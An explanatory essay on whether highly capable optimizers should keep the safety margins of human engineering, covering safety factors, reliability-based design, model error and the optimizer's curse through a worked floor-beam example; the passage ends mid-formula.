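# Should highly capable optimizers keep the safety margins that human engineering uses?

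## What is a safety margin, and what do engineers use it for?

A safety margin is the difference between what something can withstand and what its designers expect it to face. Engineers build margins into bridges, aircraft, boilers and cranes, and toxicologists apply the same idea when they set the amount of a chemical that people can safely eat. A stronger bridge takes more steel, and a stronger aircraft carries extra weight on every flight, though on most days the extra strength isn't needed. Anyone who wants a cheaper or lighter design will therefore consider reducing the margin early on.

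*A history of the safety factors* (2011), an article in the journal *The Structural Engineer*, opens with the oddity that engineers using computers calculate loads and stresses to a precision of 0.01 per cent and then add a safety margin of 50 to 100 per cent. A design program that compares millions of shapes, or an AI system that forecasts loads more accurately than any engineer, would seem to need a smaller margin than people do, but whether it does depends on what the margin is for, and engineers have never fully agreed about that.

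### Load, strength and a beam

The load on a system is what it must bear, and its strength is what it can bear. Both terms come from structural engineering but apply more widely. The load on a hospital, for example, is its patients, and its strength is the number it can treat. Suppose a designer expects a floor beam to carry 100 kilonewtons (kN), about the weight of ten tonnes, and the beam can hold 200 kN before it breaks. Its safety factor, the ratio of strength to expected load, is 2. Its safety margin, the difference between the two, is 100 kN. In *Safe Design*, the philosopher Hansson (2006) distinguishes a factor, which multiplies the expected load, from a margin, which is added to it. The minimum distance that keeps aircraft apart in the air is a margin in this narrow sense. People also use "safety margin" for reserves of every kind.

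Building codes often split the single factor into parts. Clausen and Cantwell (2007), in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, give a simplified version of the rule:

γS × S ≤ R ÷ γR

S is the load, R is the strength, and the two γ terms are partial safety factors, each equal to 1 or more. The design passes if the strength divided by γR is at least the load multiplied by γS. With γS at 1.5 and γR at 4/3, the beam just passes (150 on each side), and the product of the two factors is the overall factor of 2. The load and strength figures usually include some reserve before designers apply either factor. Designers commonly choose a load that the real one has only a 5 per cent chance of exceeding, and a strength that 95 per cent of specimens will exceed.

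An optimizer is any process, human or machine, that searches many options for the one that scores best on a stated objective. Suppose a program chooses the beam, its objective is low cost, and it may consider only beams with a safety factor of at least 2. A human designer working from a catalogue might have settled for a beam that holds 230 kN because it was in stock and met the requirement. The program instead thins the beam, since every millimetre off the depth lowers the cost, until it holds exactly 200 kN, the minimum allowed. The required factor is then a binding constraint, which means that the best-scoring option exactly reaches the limit and relaxing the limit would improve the score. If the required factor were 1.5, the program would return a beam that holds 150 kN. If the beam only had to carry its expected load, the program would return one that holds 100 kN, which a crowded party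 or a flaw in the steel would break.

Halving the bending strength of a solid rectangular beam of fixed width saves only about 29 per cent of the material, because strength rises with the square of the depth while the amount of material rises in proportion to the depth. That is a good trade unless the beam is ever loaded to 101 kN. Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors* describes a similar trade-off in trees. A stem with strength to spare can survive a storm even after insects have damaged it, but the tree may lose the competition for light to a taller, more slender neighbour.

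Human designers rarely push the trade-off between safety and cost to its limit. Clausen and Cantwell compare safety factor rules to satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that is good enough. In the version of satisficing that fits best, a company that finds a drug safe enough stops looking for safer ones and works on making it cheaper. A design program follows the same two steps, with safety as a constraint and cost as the objective, but it cuts cost far more thoroughly than people do.

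### Where the numbers came from

Builders have added extra strength since antiquity, but explicit numbers are recent. The *Oxford English Dictionary*'s earliest citation for "safety factor" is from *A Manual of Applied Mechanics* (1858) by the Scottish engineer W. J. M. Rankine. In the 1860s the German railway engineer August Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts in tension. Toxicologists adopted the idea later. In 1954 Arnold Lehman and O. Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed dividing a dose that did no harm to laboratory animals by 100 to set an acceptable human intake. Regulators still use 100, and now often explain it as a factor of 10 for the difference between animals and people, multiplied by another 10 for the differences among people.

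Engineers have often settled on a safety factor first and explained it later, and the aircraft factor of 1.5 is the best-documented case. In September 1900 Wilbur Wright wrote to his father that he was building his machine to hold about five times his own weight. By the 1920s American designers were working to a specified "load factor", the multiple of an aircraft's weight that its structure had to bear without breaking. They generally assumed that this gave a safety factor of 2, meaning that pilots would impose at most half the design load. Muller and Schmid (1978) show in *Factor of Safety*, their history for the US Air Force, that this assumption was weak, because no rule held pilots to that limit. In 1924 James Doolittle pulled a PW-1 fighter out of level flight at 162.5 miles per hour and recorded 7.8 times the force of gravity in an aircraft with a design load factor of 8.5, which left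 a real safety factor of about 1.09.

A few years later engineers measured the air loads on another fighter, the PW-9, and found that those on its tail reached two-thirds of the design values. The first report, from 1930, assumed that the safety factor should be 2 and concluded that the design loads were too low. A later Air Corps evaluation of the same measurements took 1.5 as the right factor and found the design loads consistent with it. Muller and Schmid remark that nobody could have supported either value statistically.

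The Air Corps adopted a safety factor of 1.5 for tail loads in 1930 and extended it to aircraft structures in general in March 1934. *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, by Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, compares the factor's history to that of the rules of baseball, which also have no single origin. Aircraft that already flew safely had an implied factor of about 1.5, and regulators made that the rule. The rule for tails came before the Air Corps began to use the new aluminium alloy that engineers sometimes cite as the source of the number. They say 1.5 was the ratio between that alloy's breaking strength and the stress at which it permanently bends, but the alloy in use at the time would have given a factor of about 1.7. US regulations still require 1.5 for airliners unless they specify something else.

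A margin that comes from experience has an advantage over a derived one, because the aircraft that survived had withstood the actual conditions of 1930s flying, along with any mistakes their designers had made. But the record does not show how much of the 50 per cent was needed for gusts, how much for weak rivets and how much for bad arithmetic, so an optimizer cannot use it to work out which part has become unnecessary.

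### Five sources of failure

Standard accounts of structural mechanics do attempt the sorting. Hansson takes from them five sources of failure for which safety factors are meant to compensate:

1. loads higher than the designer foresaw, as when tenants fill an office with paper archives;
2. materials worse than the designer foresaw, such as a weak batch of steel;
3. an imperfect theory of how the structure fails;
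4. failure mechanisms that nobody yet knows about;
5. human error, for instance in the design.

Loads and materials vary, and people can measure the variation by breaking hundreds of steel samples in a laboratory or recording decades of gusts. Variation that engineers can describe with a probability distribution is called scatter. From the distributions of load and strength, they can calculate a failure probability, which is the chance that load exceeds strength within a stated period. In reliability-based design, engineers choose margins to meet a target failure probability.

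Hansson describes a problem that specialists call distribution arbitrariness. Engineers often have too few test results to tell whether a property follows, say, a gamma or a lognormal distribution. The two curves nearly coincide in the middle but diverge in the tails, where structures fail and data are scarcest.

Suppose that, across many beams like this one, the heaviest load in a working life averages 100 kN with a standard deviation of 20 kN. The chance that it exceeds 120 kN is between 15 and 16 per cent on both the gamma and lognormal curves, so an engineer with a modest set of measurements could hardly tell which curve is right. The chance that it exceeds 200 kN is about 1 in 29,000 on the gamma curve and about 1 in 6,300 on the lognormal. From the same data, an optimizer that accepts a failure chance of up to 1 in 10,000 would pass the beam if it assumed the gamma curve and reject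 it if it assumed the lognormal.

Imperfect theory, unknown mechanisms and human error are harder still, because they are faults in the calculation or in what it is based on. They make up much of what engineers call model error, the difference between what a model predicts and what happens, including causes of failure that the model omits. Breaking more steel samples does not measure a mechanism that nobody thought to test for. Hansson finds it hard to see how a calculation could adjust for the possibility that it is wrong.

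Engineers also have difficulty predicting how people will react to a design. Drivers whose cars had better brakes are known to have driven faster or braked later, which offset part of the improvement. An engineer sizing the first such brakes had no data on how often drivers would do this.

The division is not perfectly sharp. A firm can count the slips that its checkers catch and use that count as some evidence about the slips they miss. Some reliability theorists go much further. Vrouwenvelder, in *Reliability based structural design*, holds that a Bayesian approach, in which probabilities express degrees of belief as well as observed frequencies, should in principle account for all the uncertainties involved. He grants that present practice still adds other safety concepts, such as designing for robustness. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*,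 argue that engineers should use probabilistic analysis to set priorities and judge the effect of safety measures, and safety factors for dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability.

A Bayesian can always assign a probability to failure from "a mechanism I have not thought of", but it is less clear that this number should be used to set the thickness of a beam. An optimizer will use it as readily as a number based on ten thousand tests.

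### The dispute over purpose

On Hansson's list, protection against error is part of what a safety factor is for. Zipay and his co-authors, structural engineers who spent much of their careers at NASA, deny this for aircraft and spacecraft. In their account the factor covers three things:

- loads in service that exceed the design limit, the highest load that the designers plan for;
- the bending and twisting of the structure under such loads;
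- parts that come out thinner than the stress analysis assumed, though still within the manufacturing tolerance.

Two aircraft incidents illustrate overload. In 1966 a BOAC Boeing 707 broke up over Gotemba, Japan, when it met a gust far above its design limit. In 1979 a TWA Boeing 727 rolled over at 39,000 feet, fell about 34,000 feet in 63 seconds and exceeded its airframe's speed limit. All 89 people on board survived.

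Their list of what the factor does not cover is longer. It does not cover variation in materials, because published strengths for aerospace alloys are already cautious statistical values. (An "A-basis" strength, for example, is one that at least 99 per cent of the material should exceed, with 95 per cent confidence.) It also does not cover poor manufacture, such as misdrilled holes, wrong fasteners or missing parts, which inspectors have to catch. If the spare strength saves a badly made aircraft, they call that "merely a serendipitous occurrence". They exclude errors of analysis and modelling because the factor existed long before the computer methods that now produce such errors. They also reject the habit, which spread through the Space Shuttle and space station programmes, of using a larger factor of 2 as a substitute for testing.

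This strictness has a sound practical reason, which is that reserve strength used up by one problem is not available for another. The beam can hold 200 kN and usually carries 100. It survives if the load rises by 40 per cent, to 140 kN, and it also survives its usual load if a bad weld cuts its strength by 35 per cent, to 130 kN. If both happen together, it breaks. A manager who accepts the weld because "the factor covers it" has therefore removed the beam's protection against the overload.

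The claim about analysis is weaker as history. Zipay and colleagues recommend Muller and Schmid's study as the best account of how the factor developed, but that study contains evidence against the claim. The Air Corps evaluation that favoured 1.5 described the extra 50 per cent as an allowance for imperfect materials, approximate analysis and ignorance of the loads. In 1939 the head of the Air Corps structures branch seriously considered lowering the factor, but took no action after hearing that it was tied to many uncertainties in aircraft design, including fatigue, variations in the thickness of materials and "inaccuracies in stress analysis". The engineers of the time were plainly thinking of errors in their own methods, which predated computer models.

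Muller and Schmid call the factor partly rational and partly arbitrary. It is rational because it reflects the ratio of design loads to flight loads in the 1920s and 1930s. They call it arbitrary because nobody knows exactly which variations in design, manufacture and operation it guards against, or how to quantify them.

Some of the disagreement is about the word "error". Zipay and colleagues at NASA mean incompetent analysis and missing parts, while Hansson means what remains after competent people have done their best. The European space-standards body ECSS explicitly separates the two. The factors in its *Structural factors of safety for spaceflight hardware* (2019) cover the chosen probability of the loads and the uncertainty in material properties and manufacture, "but not a lack of engineering effort". ECSS thus agrees with Zipay and colleagues about carelessness but disagrees about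 materials and manufacture.

ECSS also requires designers to apply a separate "model factor" for uncertainty in the mathematical models that predict loads and vibrations. It is typically 1.2 at the start of a new satellite design, and designers may lower it step by step to 1.0 as tests show that the model and the measurements agree. For launch vehicles, they must add a "margin policy factor" to account for, among other things, poorly known failure modes, the interaction of different loads, and untested zones. They must justify its value, but ECSS describes no similar process for lowering it to 1.0.

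### What each reading means for an optimizer

If a safety factor covers only the three items NASA lists, an optimizer has a fairly direct argument for cutting it, because better instruments and forecasts can reduce the uncertainty in all three. An optimizer that measured every part as built and predicted every gust more closely could ask for a proportionally lower factor. NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* sets minimum factors, including 1.4 for metal structures, but allows lower ones if an adequate engineering risk assessment justifies them.

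Zipay and colleagues estimate that lowering the aircraft safety factor from 1.5 to 1.25 would save about 10.5 per cent of structural weight, but they advise against it, warning that it would also increase the number of overloads the structure could not withstand. They suggest that a manager who wants a lighter vehicle use tighter tolerances, hand-picked materials and structural optimization software, and look for needless conservatism in the assumed loads. They would thus let the optimizer reduce weight but not the safety factor, since nobody can anticipate every load.

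If their reading is right and the factor protects against mistakes only by luck, an optimizer has no instruction to preserve that protection. Muller and Schmid discuss a civil-engineering study in which simplified methods of analysis had put up to 70 per cent more steel into structures than a rigorous analysis would have required. The study ended with the question of whether structures designed by computer to the same rules would still be safe enough. A computer could leave out the extra steel and still meet the required factor of 2, but the structure would be weaker.

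On Hansson's reading, the optimizer has a weaker claim to reduce the margin. Suppose it knows the load on the beam perfectly and has tested the steel to destruction, so that no scatter remains. If the reserve were there only for scatter, the beam's capacity could be cut to 100 kN. But if part of the reserve is there for imperfect theory, unknown mechanisms and human error, that part has to stay, because what the optimizer has learned about loads and steel does not address those risks. Hansson would keep lifeboats even on a ship that calculation shows to be practically unsinkable. He does not say how large the remaining part should be, though. His argument shows that the factor should exceed 1, but it supports 1.1 as well as 4, so an optimizer that must return one particular beam needs some other basis for choosing the factor.

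The ECSS scheme comes closest to giving the optimizer a usable rule. Suppose that 1.2 of the beam's overall factor of 2 is an allowance for an unproven model. Tests that confirm the model would then justify a factor of about 1.67 and a beam that holds 167 kN, while the rest of the margin would stay until there was evidence for reducing it too. A finer simulation or the optimizer's confidence in its own results would not justify the cut, because neither checks the model's predictions against measurements. The scheme works best for structures that can be tested on a rig. It helps less with systems that nobody can test at full scale, or whose failures would be too harmful to risk.

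Clausen and Cantwell's question about people can also be put to machines: why use a safety factor at all, when decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected value? That value is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its worth:

EV(A) = Σ PrA(oi) × V(oi)

They answer that computing the sum takes time and attention, the probabilities of the bad outcomes, and a common scale for values as different as building costs and human health. A safety factor spares people all of this. A highly capable optimizer has computing time to spare, and for scatter it may have far better probabilities than any engineer. It has no such advantage for causes of failure that its model leaves out, and computation cannot settle how much steel a stranger's safety is worth.

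Whether such an optimizer should keep human safety margins therefore depends on three problems. The first is how much reserve it needs against errors in the same model it uses to size that reserve. The second is the risk to bystanders, who may be harmed by a decision they neither make nor stand to gain from. The owner of the thinned beam keeps the saving, but people working on the floor below bear part of the risk. The third is that conditions change. The program fitted the beam to a load of 100 kN on the day of the design, and the new tenants, the rust and the request to store a little more upstairs all come later.

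## How much margin does a better-informed designer need?

A designer who knows more about loads and materials can use less material without accepting a higher calculated risk. Structural engineers turned this idea into a working method in the second half of the twentieth century. The method provides the best argument for letting a highly capable optimizer cut margins, because it quantifies how much each gain in knowledge can reduce them.

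### From a safety factor to a failure probability

The floor beam has an expected load of 100 kN and a strength of 200 kN. Across many such beams, the heaviest load in 50 years varies with the tenants, and the strength varies with the steel. An engineer can draw each as a curve that is high over common values and low over rare ones. The two curves overlap a little, where an unusually heavy load could meet an unusually weak beam, and the failure probability depends on the size of that overlap. A thicker beam moves the strength curve further from the load curve. Better information makes the curves narrower, so they can be closer together without overlapping more.

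In *Factors of safety*, the engineer and blogger Dr. Drang (2025) contrasts an office floor with a water tank. An office might hold a few desks or a great deal of paper, but a tank can hold only as much water as fits inside it. The tank's load distribution is therefore narrow, so its designer can use a lower safety factor and still make it acceptably safe.

To put this into numbers, engineers subtract the load S from the strength R. The beam survives as long as the difference is above zero. If both quantities follow normal distributions (bell curves), the reliability index, or beta, is the average difference divided by its standard deviation:

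β = (μR − μS) ÷ √(σR² + σS²)

Here μ is an average and σ is a standard deviation. If the load and the strength each have a standard deviation of 20 kN, beta is 100 ÷ 28.3, or about 3.5, and the chance of failure is about 1 in 5,000. That chance falls steeply as beta rises, from about 1 in 1,000 at a beta of 3.1 to about 1 in 100,000 at 4.3.

The structural engineer Alfred Freudenthal made the early case for designing this way. Freudenthal (1956) proposed that engineers derive safety factors from the expected variation in loads and materials and from the economics of the structure. In *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* (1962), he argued that the failure probability should replace the conventional safety factor, or at least serve as the only rational measure of safety. Strength and load both vary, so their ratio varies too, and a single value such as 2 describes only the middle of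 its distribution. He also tied safety to a period of use, and considered designing for an infinite life as unrealistic as designing for no chance of failure.

The beam example supports him. Suppose three beams each have a safety factor of 2, and so pass a rule that requires it. Suppose also that load and strength follow lognormal distributions, which cannot fall below zero and have a longer upper tail than the bell curve. If the first beam has a typical spread of 20 per cent in the load and 10 per cent in the strength, its failure probability is about 1 in 1,000. Doubling both spreads for the second beam raises the probability to about 1 in 17, and halving them for the third lowers it to less than 1 in 3 billion.

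### Targets and building codes

A designer who works with failure probabilities needs a target. The British edition of the main European standard for structural design, *BS EN 1990:2002+A1:2005* (2005), recommends a beta of at least 3.8 over 50 years for the structural members of homes, offices and similar buildings. That corresponds to a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000. The equivalent one-year target is 4.7. The 50-year target rises to 4.3 for grandstands and concert halls, where a collapse could kill many people, and falls to 3.3 for greenhouses and farm stores.

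Most engineers never calculate these probabilities. They use the partial safety factors in the codes, and code writers can choose those factors to meet a target. The Eurocode procedure starts with a "design load" and a "design strength", both deliberately pessimistic. For a beta of 3.8, the load has about a 0.4 per cent chance of exceeding its design value, and the strength has about a 0.1 per cent chance of falling below its design value. The beam passes if the design strength is at least the design load.

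Suppose the median load on the beam (the value that half of all such loads exceed) is 100 kN, and the spreads are again 20 per cent for load and 10 per cent for strength. Engineers would normally look up the load that has a 5 per cent chance of being exceeded, which is 139 kN. The design load is 170 kN, so the partial factor on the load is 170 ÷ 139, or about 1.23. The same steps give a factor of about 1.15 for the strength. An engineer can apply both factors without knowing about beta, and the beam then needs a median strength of about 231 kN.

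Structural codes already allow smaller margins where engineers know more. American engineers typically multiply the load from people and furniture by 1.6 but the building's own weight by only 1.2, because, as Dr. Drang explains, they know that weight more accurately. The European standard allows a lower factor on a material if inspectors check it more strictly than the rules demand. An optimizer that offered better measurements to justify a thinner beam would be extending this practice.

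### What better data can save

How much thinner could the beam be? For lognormal load and strength, the required ratio of median strength to median load is:

mR ÷ mS = exp(β × √(VR² + VS²))

VR and VS are the standard deviations of the logarithms of strength and load. When they are small, they are close to the percentage spreads used above. The formula follows from the definition of beta, which is the average difference between the two logarithms divided by the standard deviation of that difference. The average is ln(mR ÷ mS) and the standard deviation is √(VR² + VS²). The beam fails when the difference, log strength minus log load, is below zero.

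With beta at 3.8, VR at 0.10 and VS at 0.20, the ratio is 2.34, so the beam needs a median strength of 234 kN. (The code's approximation came within 2 per cent of this.) Suppose an optimizer halves both VR and VS by testing the steel that the builders will use and forecasting the load from the tenant's records. The ratio drops to 1.53. By this calculation, a beam with a median strength of 153 kN is now as safe as a 234 kN beam was before, and if only the depth changes, it contains about 19 per cent less material.

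This result assumes that the formulas for the beam's load and strength are exactly right. Vrouwenvelder points out that every model is an approximation, which is why reliability analysts add a term for model error. Suppose its log standard deviation is 0.15, so that the true ratio of strength to load typically differs from the calculated one by about 15 per cent in either direction. More data about steel and tenants do not reduce this error. Its square joins the other two under the root, and the required ratios become larger:

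| | Original scatter | Scatter halved | No scatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model error | 2.34 | 1.53 | 1.00 |
| Model error of 0.15 | 2.78 | 2.04 | 1.77 |

Better data still save a lot of steel, but an optimizer that knew the load and the steel perfectly would still need a ratio of 1.77. Halving the scatter lowers the ratio by 0.74, and removing the rest lowers it by only another 0.27. Because the terms add as squares, the largest contributes disproportionately to the total. Model error makes up 31 per cent of the total variance at first and 64 per cent once the scatter has halved. At that point the designer would gain more from testing whole beams against the model than from measuring more steel.

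The figure of 0.15 is only an illustration. Without scatter, the remaining ratio would be 1.21 for a model error of 0.05 and 3.13 for an error of 0.30. The margin that a very well-informed designer needs therefore depends mainly on how wrong the model may be, which is much harder to measure than the strength of steel.

An optimizer that ignores model error makes a bigger mistake as its data improve. With the original scatter, it would choose the 234 kN beam. If the model error is really 0.15, that beam's failure probability is about 1 in 1,250, or 11 times the target. With the scatter halved, it would choose the 153 kN beam, with a failure probability of about 1 in 86, or 160 times the target. With no scatter left, it would choose a beam calculated to hold exactly 100 kN, and half of such beams would fail.

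New information can also call for a larger margin, because a measurement that reduces uncertainty may still show that a structure is weaker than expected. Vrouwenvelder gives the example of engineers who inspect a steel structure for fatigue cracks in its tenth year. The calculated reliability index, beta, rises at first because they know more about the structure's condition. Later it drops below the original forecast because the inspection result was somewhat disappointing. An optimizer that removed steel after good results and did nothing after bad ones would make its structures less safe with every round of testing.

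### The margin worth paying for

So far the target of 3.8 has simply been given. A designer can instead work out the target, by choosing the margin that minimizes the cost of building plus the expected cost of failure:

Total cost = C + Pf × L

Making a beam thicker raises the building cost C but lowers the expected loss Pf × L, where Pf is the failure probability and L is the loss if the structure fails. The best margin is the one at which the last euro spent on steel reduces the expected loss by one euro.

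Suppose that the beam with a strength of 200 kN costs €1,000, that its cost rises with the amount of material, and that a collapse would cost €1 million. Ignoring model error, the cheapest overall choice with the original scatter is a ratio of about 2.46, which gives a failure probability of about 1 in 34,000. With the scatter halved, the best ratio is about 1.61 and the failure probability is about 1 in 89,000. The better-informed owner uses less steel and also runs a lower risk. Extra strength removes more risk when the curves are narrow, which makes a lower failure probability worth paying for.

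The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), a group of reliability specialists, gives similar advice. Its *Target Reliability* recommends values of beta based on cost-benefit analysis of simple example structures. Where load and strength both vary by less than 10 per cent, JCSS recommends a higher target because designers can reach it with very little effort. Where either varies by more than 40 per cent, as in many earthquake and accident cases, it recommends a lower target because a higher one would cost too much. An optimizer that keeps beta at 3.8 while its data improve uses the whole gain to save steel, although under the cost-benefit analysis some of it should go towards more safety.

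JCSS recommends one-year values from 3.1, where failure matters little and safety is expensive, to 4.7, where failure would be grave and safety is cheap. It recommends 4.2 for the most common case. The Eurocode's one-year value for ordinary buildings is 4.7, which means a failure probability about ten times lower. Vrouwenvelder criticizes the Eurocode for setting its target without considering the cost of extra safety, although under the theory the target should depend on that cost. In the beam example, going from 4.2 to 4.7 takes about 12 per cent more strength.

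The method is least settled where people may die. L must then include a monetary value for their lives, and JCSS concedes that the best level of reliability becomes more controversial. Some engineers instead calculate the cost per life saved and compare it with that of similar systems. Vrouwenvelder adds that there may be ethical or legal reasons to cap the yearly risk to people, whatever the cost calculation shows. For structures whose failure would cost many times more than their construction, JCSS recommends a full cost-benefit analysis and warns that the structure perhaps should not be built.

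### A test on bones

Natural selection is one test of the idea that minimizing cost leaves a reserve. It is an optimizer in the broad sense, because variants that leave more descendants become more common, and no building code requires it to keep a margin. The physiologist Samuel Meltzer argued in a 1906 lecture that animals have safety factors much as machines do. Hicks and Wang report in *Safety factors as a ‘design’ principle of animal form and function* that several of his contemporaries thought excess capacity could not exist in living things, because nature wastes neither material nor energy.

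Later measurements supported Meltzer. The zoologist Alexander (1992) reports in *Optimization of Skeletal Structure in Vertebrates* that the long bones of animals in strenuous activity commonly have safety factors between 2 and 5. Andrew Biewener found factors of about 2 to 4 in animals as different in size as hopping rats and charging elephants. Modern design codes that use a single factor usually set it in the same range, according to *Estimating three-dimensional outflow and pressure gradients within the human eye*, a study that applies the concept to the optic nerve.

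Alexander had explained the reserve in 1981 with a theory that closely resembles the engineers' cost calculation. A thicker bone breaks less often but takes more energy to grow and move. He treated the probability of a break multiplied by the harm it does as a kind of insurance premium. The best safety factor minimizes the sum of this premium and the energy used. His theory predicts large factors where a break is very harmful, especially if loads are also hard to predict. If a break does too little harm, the best factor is zero and the bone should disappear over the course of evolution.

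Suppose a break harms an animal ten times as much as growing and using a bone with a safety factor of 1, and the greatest load in a lifetime has a log standard deviation of 0.3. In Alexander's model, the best safety factor is then about 2.0, and about 1.2 per cent of bones break. With half the variation in load, the best factor is about 1.5. Observed fracture rates are of the same order, with healed fractures in about 0.5 per cent of long bones in birds and 3 per cent in some human populations, but this doesn't confirm the model because the ratio of ten is a guess. Alexander regrets that biologists can hardly test the theory quantitatively. They measure the demands of growth in energy and the harm from breaks in deaths, and nobody knows how to convert one into the other.

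The differences between the reserves are better evidence than their average size. The left and right bones of a bird are nearly equal in strength. Alexander infers from this that strength varies little and that bones need their reserve mainly against unpredictable loads. Tendons that store energy in running have much smaller reserves than bones. The muscle attached to a tendon can pull only so hard, which limits the load, just as the size of a tank limits the weight of water it can hold.

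Jared Diamond extended the idea to organs. For example, he compared the fastest rate at which an intestine can absorb a nutrient with the normal rate. According to Hicks and Wang, he noted that many such capacities differ by 20 per cent or less among wild animals in the same population. He concluded that selection acts against both too much capacity and too little, so the reserves are probably not just leftovers.

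Other explanations are possible, however. A bone must be stiff as well as strong, because muscles waste effort if the bone bends. Alexander and his colleagues calculated the thickness that would minimize the combined weight of bone and muscle, and it gave a safety factor of about 3. Some of the reserve strength in bones may therefore be a side effect of the need for stiffness. Nesse, Labov and Madhavan (2025) add in *Explanations for failures in designed and evolved systems* that selection maximizes the transmission of genes, often at the expense of health and robustness, and that it can only modify existing bodies, so it does not reach perfect designs.

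The fracture rates also show how much the objective matters. Bones have safety factors like those of buildings, but they break at least 70 times as often as the Eurocode's target would allow for a beam, and that count of healed fractures leaves out the animals that died before healing. A process that economizes on resources can therefore keep a reserve and still accept a failure rate far higher than building standards allow.

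### How far to trust the probabilities

All these calculations depend on the tails of the distributions, which engineers know poorly. The Eurocode's background calculations usually treated variable loads such as wind and snow as normally distributed "for simplicity", although its drafters acknowledge that extreme-value distributions, which describe the largest of many events, would be more appropriate. For a load with an average of 100 kN and a standard deviation of 20 kN, the normal curve gives a design load of 153 kN, while the Gumbel curve, a common extreme-value distribution, gives 177 kN. An optimizer could therefore reduce the beam's required strength by about 14 per cent just by choosing the normal curve.

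The answer is also hard to check against experience. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a type of beam has a failure probability of at most 7 in 100,000 over 50 years, engineers would have to watch about 41,000 of them for 50 years without seeing one fail. More computing power does not shorten the wait. An optimizer can combine evidence from other structures and from tests of parts, but it then relies on a model to connect that evidence to the beam.

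*BS EN 1990:2002+A1:2005* describes the failure probability and beta as "only notional" values that do not necessarily represent actual failure rates. Engineers use them to compare structures and to keep the rules consistent. Actual failures depend heavily on human error, which the partial factors do not cover. The standard deals with gross errors separately, through supervision and inspection, and for the most important buildings an outside organisation checks the calculations. The JCSS targets also exclude failures due to human error or ignorance.

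The Eurocode's drafters fitted most of its partial factors to a long tradition of building rather than deriving them from probabilities. They say that full probabilistic methods are seldom used to set codes because the statistics are often missing. The American factors have a similar origin. The engineer Galambos describes the traditional safety factors as the product of past successes and failures, along with research on how structures behave. Partial factors remain the main method in the Eurocode's planned successor, according to UNI's *Scope of FprEN 1990*.

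This weakens but doesn't defeat the case for cutting the factors. Designers can still use notional probabilities to judge which of two beams is safer, or whether to spend the next euro on thicker steel or better welds. Those comparisons suffer less if every probability is too low by a similar amount. Setting the absolute size of a margin requires more accurate probabilities, because an error in the probability then becomes an error in the thickness of the beam.

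Doorn and Hansson reach much the same conclusion. They argue that in most applications there is too much uncertainty for probabilistic analysis to give an objective probability of failure or an objective value for the damage, so they think it should complement safety factors rather than replace them.

On this view, recalculating beta does not by itself justify cutting the part of the margin that covers more than scatter. According to the Eurocode, most buildings that follow its partial factors can be expected to have a beta above the minimum of 3.8. An optimizer whose only constraint was a beta of at least 3.8 would remove steel until it reached that minimum, and its beams would be weaker than the ones whose record gave engineers confidence in the code.

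## Does optimization itself use up margins?

The failure probabilities in the beam example depend on the assumption that the model's errors are random and as likely to underrate a beam as to overrate it. That is reasonable for a beam chosen before its strength was calculated, but much less so for one that a program picked from thousands because its calculated strength was the highest. A high figure can come from a good design or from an error that overrates the beam, and the search selects for both. Optimization can also produce a design for which small departures from the model do severe damage, even though the same model would be accurate enough for other designs.

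### How a search selects errors

Suppose ten beam designs use the same amount of steel and each can hold 200 kN. A program estimates each design's strength with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 kN. The estimates are right on average, but the highest of the ten averages 215 kN, and the program picks that design. If it then thins the beam until the estimate falls to the required 200 kN, the real strength drops to about 185 kN, and the beam loses 15 kN of its margin.

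Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The best-looking option tends to be worse than its estimate, because an option is more likely to be chosen if its estimate is too high. In their example of equally good options, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, the chosen option is overrated by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error when there are 3 options and 1.54 when there are 10. If F(v) is the chance that one estimate falls below v, the chance that all n do is F(v)ⁿ, which shrinks as n grows, so the highest estimate tends to rise. With 1,000 options, the chance that at least one estimate is more than three standard deviations too high is 74 per cent, and the chosen option is overrated by an average of 3.24 standard deviations.

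An optimizer that is twice as accurate but searches 1,000 designs therefore overrates its choice by 1.62 of the original units, slightly more than the cruder designer who compared ten. Greater accuracy can still outweigh the effect of a wider search, because the overrating grows more and more slowly as the number of designs rises. An optimizer that compared a million designs would need errors about a third as large as the cruder designer's to match that designer's overrating of 1.54.

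The effect on safety can be worse than these averages suggest. With the original scatter and a model error of 0.15, a calculated strength 2.78 times the load met the Eurocode's target of about 7 failures in 100,000. If a program picks the design with the highest calculated strength from ten equally strong designs and trims it to that ratio, the failure probability is about 1 in 1,800, nearly 8 times the target. For a better program with half the model error, the formula allows a ratio of 2.45. If that program also searches 1,000 designs, its beam has a failure probability of about 1 in 530. It overestimates the strength of its chosen design by about as much as the first program did, but has a smaller margin because the formula allows a lower ratio for a more accurate model.

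Overrating is greatest when the options are equally good, because only error then determines which one the program picks. Smith and Winkler also considered three options whose true values lie some distance apart. The overrating is 0.54 when that distance is one standard deviation of the error, and 0.07 when it is three. The original article gave the first figure as 0.22, but Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected it after a reader noticed a mistake in the simulation.

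Errors that several options share also weaken the curse. If one formula overrates every beam by the same 10 kN, picking the highest estimate adds nothing to that error, but the ordinary margin for model error still has to cover it. When a design program tries a million slight variations on one beam, selection probably adds much less error than it would with a million independent estimates, but the error the variations share remains in full.

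The curse does not mean that the program chose badly. The statistician Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the trouble lies in an over-optimistic value, and all ten beams in the example were equally good. The harm came from using the winner's estimate to decide how much steel to remove. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate these two kinds of loss with an identity:

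(estimate of the choice − its true value) − (estimate of the choice − true value of the best option) = true value of the best option − true value of the choice

The right-hand side is the regret, what the chooser loses by not picking the best option. It depends only on which option the chooser picks, while a margin also depends on how accurate the estimate is.

### Correcting the estimate

A designer can remove the curse by treating every estimate with some scepticism. The Bayesian method starts from a prior, a probability distribution for the strength of such beams before anyone has calculated the strength of this one. If the prior and the errors are both normal, the corrected estimate is:

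corrected estimate = prior mean + w × (estimate − prior mean), with w = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

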